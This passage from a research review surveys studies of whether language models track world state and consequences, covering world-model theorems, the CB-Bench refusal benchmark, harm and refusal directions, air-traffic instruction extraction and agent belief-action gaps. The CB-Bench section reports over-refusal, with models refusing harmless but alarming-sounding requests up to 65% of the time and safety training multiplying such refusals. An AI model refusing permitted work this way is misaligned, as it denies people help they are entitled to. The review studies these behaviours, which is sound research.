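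With a simulator that kept an explicit record of the state and could consult rules drawn from past games, 88% of tasks succeeded in simulation and 85% on replay. Because this simulator had both the rules and the record, the improvement doesn't show that the prompted model was unable to track state. The prompted model may not have known which commands the game accepts. In a separate test of single predictions with GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the rules and past examples to the prompt raised the average score from 69.5 to 74.4, while record-keeping alone raised it only to 70.8. Missing knowledge of the environment seems to have been the larger problem in that test, though record-keeping has less chance to help when only single steps are tested.

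These studies tested models that were at or near the frontier in 2026 but have since been replaced by newer ones. They show that language models can often predict effects when asked, but not whether agents make such predictions before they act. The Qwen Team found that training a model to predict environments made it a better agent on seven benchmarks, which suggests that the two abilities are connected. But this training also gives a model a lot of practice with the commands and formats that agents use, which may explain some of the improvement.

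### What success at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A goal in their theorem is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. An agent is good enough if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

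The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a block succeed with some probability p that we want to know. We give the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press the red button, then make 100 attempts of which at most k succeed
- press the blue button, then make 100 attempts of which more than k succeed

The robot can't change how often an attempt works, so a competent robot presses the button that goes with the more likely result. If k is 10, it presses blue, and if k is 95, it presses red. We vary k until we find where the robot switches. If it switches near 70, p is about 0.7.

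For a deterministic agent, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model of the world must be. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an optimal agent that pursues only immediate results give no information about these probabilities, so such an agent needs no world model.

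The theorem's bound is loose for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for depth 101 is about 0.005, five times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without tracking a one-in-a-thousand failure that wipes a disk.

The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though the resulting estimate is less accurate, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. But it still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't directly cover irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, whose consequences we would most like an agent to know.

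The proof estimates p using only the agent's policy, the function from histories and goals to actions. It is therefore a result about the agent's denotation, not the steps it uses to compute an action. A table listing the right button for every goal would give the same estimate of p, even though no entry contains the number 0.7 for a researcher to find or edit. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The method can also miss knowledge, because an agent that predicts well but plans badly may not meet the proof's conditions.

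The experiments recovered a fairly accurate model of a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, even from an agent that failed completely at some goals. It is not yet known whether frontier language models meet the theorem's conditions in any realistic environment. But the proof needs only n goals of the two-button kind, so researchers could try it on a current model in a toy world.

### Alarming words and harmful results

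A model that refuses a request might be reacting to how the request sounds or to what would happen if it complied. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan et al., 2025) introduces CB-Bench, a benchmark that varies the two independently, as the crossed test does for commands. Each request combines a background sentence that sounds either alarming or calm with a question whose answer would be either harmful or harmless. The benchmark has 150 sets of the four combinations, for a total of 600 requests. Asking how to kill a Python process, a familiar example from outside the benchmark, sounds alarming but is harmless because it only means stopping a program.

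The table shows the errors that 12 models made when wording and outcome disagreed.

| Model | Answered a harmful request in calm words | Refused a harmless request in alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 18% | 57% |
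| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 84% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 78% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 68% | 9% |
| QwQ 32B | 65% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17% | 46% |

A model that judged requests only by their wording would make two errors every time: answering harmful requests in calm words and refusing harmless requests in alarming words. A model that judged only by outcomes would make neither error, and one that refused a fixed share of requests at random would have error rates that add up to 100%. For these 12 models, the sum ranges from 58% to 92%, so every model refused harmful requests in calm words more often than harmless requests in alarming words. Llama 3.1, for example, refused 78% of the first and 43% of the second. Wu and colleagues call the problem "consequence-blindness". The errors are large, but the term is too strong because outcomes had some influence on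 every model.

They also conclude that training models to reason makes the problem worse, mainly by making them refuse more often. This fits the results for Qwen3, but not those for QwQ or the DeepSeek models, which refused fewer than 10% of the harmless requests and answered most of the harmful ones.

Wu and colleagues tested whether training could help by fine-tuning two other models on 4,000 examples of reasoning about consequences. For comparison, they tried ordinary safety reasoning on the same prompts.

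| Model and training | Answered harmful, calm | Refused harmless, alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 60.6% | 26.0% |
| with ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% |
| with reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no extra training | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| with ordinary safety reasoning | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| with reasoning about consequences | 20.0% | 51.3% |

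Harmful answers fell sharply, but refusals of harmless requests doubled or tripled. Most of this change also appeared with ordinary safety reasoning. Both error rates were only 2 to 5 points lower with reasoning about consequences than with ordinary safety reasoning.

A probe suggested that the models represented more about outcomes than their answers showed. Wu and colleagues trained it only on requests in which wording and outcome agreed, so it could have learned to detect either one. When they tested it on mismatched requests, its predictions matched the outcome almost perfectly in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B and less well in later layers. However, harmful questions contain different words from harmless ones even when neither sounds alarming, so the probe may have detected these words without the model representing any outcome.

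All 12 models are small or old, and nobody seems to have published a crossed test of this kind on frontier models. Newer work instead examines where open models store information about harm.

### Separate directions for harm and refusal

According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at a later position. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

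Other researchers have found a similar split. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, especially late ones in Llama 3.1, and that the pattern holds in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which the signal for harm was strongest at layer 9, while the change that accompanies a refusal kept growing into the late layers. The two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.10. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes safety failures in languages with little training data to how the model acts on its representations rather than to the representations themselves.

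Separate directions don't show what a refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, investigated this in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, by copying larger and larger parts of its representation of moral content between matched requests. Each increase had a stronger effect on the model's moral judgments, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single direction for harm could produce. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral content. A less decisive check on other models gave mixed results, with refusal in Llama 3.1 responding to moral content broadly.

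The copied activations changed what the model did, so this is evidence about use. But researchers usually find a harm direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so the direction may partly track alarming subjects rather than harm. Even a direction that tracked harm perfectly would represent very little about consequences. It could give the same value to deleting a file and leaking it, although the two have very different effects.

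### Recovering the words of an instruction

In air traffic control, a few words can change what an instruction permits. Adding "after RIVER" to "climb to flight level 350" means the aircraft may climb only once it has passed a point called RIVER. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to extract the actions and details from 500 instructions that controllers had labelled by hand.

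They scored the answers in two main ways. The first score counts every kind of detail equally. The second gives each detail a weight w, based on ratings from 40 controllers, and makes an essential omission very costly:

score = exp( Σ w·log(m + 0.00001) / Σ w )

where m is 1 if the model recovered the detail and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model gets the aircraft's call sign and altitude right (weight 1 each) but drops "after RIVER" (weight 0.5). It has found two of the three details, but its score is only 0.1.

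GPT-5.4 scored 0.737 on the first measure and 0.541 on the second, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.308 and 0.109. Some of the drop from the first measure to the second comes from the second's harsher formula, so the drop alone doesn't show that models have special trouble with consequences. Still, one reason to prefer the second measure is that it correlated more closely with controllers' ratings of 200 of the answers (0.68, compared with 0.44 for the first).

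The results for particular details are more informative. With a plain prompt, four models recovered an average of 21% of headings and 19% of conditions such as "after RIVER". Adding rules and worked examples to the prompt raised these figures to 77% and 54%. Many of the missing headings were in the original answers, but inside a neighbouring piece of text, which counted as wrong under the strict scoring. Much of the original failure was therefore in labelling. Conditions remained the weakest of these details even with help, which fits the view of Chang and colleagues that models tend to treat a condition as an optional modifier. GPT-5.4 took the test only with the plain prompt, so we don't know how many of its errors were also due to labelling.

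Pilots repeat instructions back to the controller, and a second test asked models to judge how dangerous an error in such a readback would be. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had been almost equally good at extracting what made instructions executable, scoring 0.338 and 0.343, but GPT-4o-mini rated the danger too low in 46% of cases and Qwen-Plus in only 5%. A model's ability to extract an instruction's content apparently doesn't determine how dangerous it rates an error in that instruction. Fine-tuning raised three small models' accuracy on the four-level danger scale from 24–38% to over 90%. But the type of error determines the danger level in this test, so the models may have learned the researchers' scale without working out what would happen to the aircraft.

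### Actions that follow the decisive fact

If a model acts on consequences, its action should change when the fact that decides the outcome changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant fact changes. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) measures this with short tasks in which a model must choose one of six actions, such as option A, option B, veto or defer. Each prompt contains a record of an event, and one field of the record determines the right choice.

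GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max chose the correct action every time when they saw either the whole record or only the decisive field. When they saw only the surrounding context, their accuracy was about 3%. In a larger experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, removing the decisive field cut accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%.

But as Jia acknowledges, the field shown on its own can contain the code for the correct action, in which case the model only has to copy it. Models also seemed to copy the field when it came from a different event, with GPT-5.4-mini following it 96% of the time and Qwen3-max 53%. A simple program that checked whether the field belonged to the right event cut this to about 3%, so the information needed to spot the mismatch was available. A harder test would state a fact, such as "this is the only copy of the file", and require the model to infer that it should veto a deletion.

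Copying is a less convincing explanation for the results of a second experiment, in which six models had to find the files responsible for 300 real software issues. Jia scored each attempt by how closely the model's choices followed the decisive information. Adding this score to other predictors, such as the model's confidence, improved the accuracy of forecasts of which attempts would succeed from 0.873 to 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a correlation, and it concerns finding the right file, not fixing the problem. Jia draws no conclusions about what happens inside the models. The best-known model in the short tasks is a small version of GPT-5.4, not a frontier system.

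### When beliefs and actions come apart

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's internal states with its choices. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. At every step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing and then chose one of four directions. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 runs.

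They trained probes to read the agent's situation from its activations just before it started reasoning and again just after it finished. Separately, they estimated how much the agent valued each possible next position, by finding the values that best explained its choices. From these they calculated a belief–action gap:

gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken)

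where both expectations use the beliefs that the probes decoded. Suppose the probes put an 80% probability on a square where moving right is worth 1 and moving up is worth 0, and 20% on a square where it is the other way round. Moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving up 0.2. An agent that moves up has a gap of 0.6, while one that moves right has a gap of 0, even if it turns out to be on the other square.

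The table shows the probes' accuracy on situations they hadn't seen in training, and the average gap over all decisions.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Agent's exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Agent's position to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

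After reasoning, the agent's actions fitted its decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become less accurate. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of reasoning didn't come from the agent knowing more accurately where it was. They also found three cases in which the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

These numbers have other possible explanations. The probes read only three tokens, and after reasoning the model may have kept its position somewhere else, since attention can still reach the original grid. The gap also depends on the estimated values, which predicted only 29% of the agent's choices before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for a random guess among four directions. The gap could shrink just because the estimates fit the later choices better. The separate question about the walls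 may have prompted the model to work out something it hadn't considered when it moved.

The researchers also edited the agent's reasoning. When they added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent switched to it every time if its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. Editing the activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, the same as a random direction. Replacing the complete activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's action at most 20.8% of the time.

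The agent may use its internal representation of the grid despite these weak effects. The edits targeted the action it favoured rather than its represented position, and the model could still read its earlier reasoning, which the edits left unchanged. Okcu and colleagues also limit their result to the layers and edits they tried. In Beckmann and colleagues' much smaller taxi model, changing the represented position usually changed the next move. A comparable test of this agent would change its represented position throughout its context and check whether it moves as if it were there.
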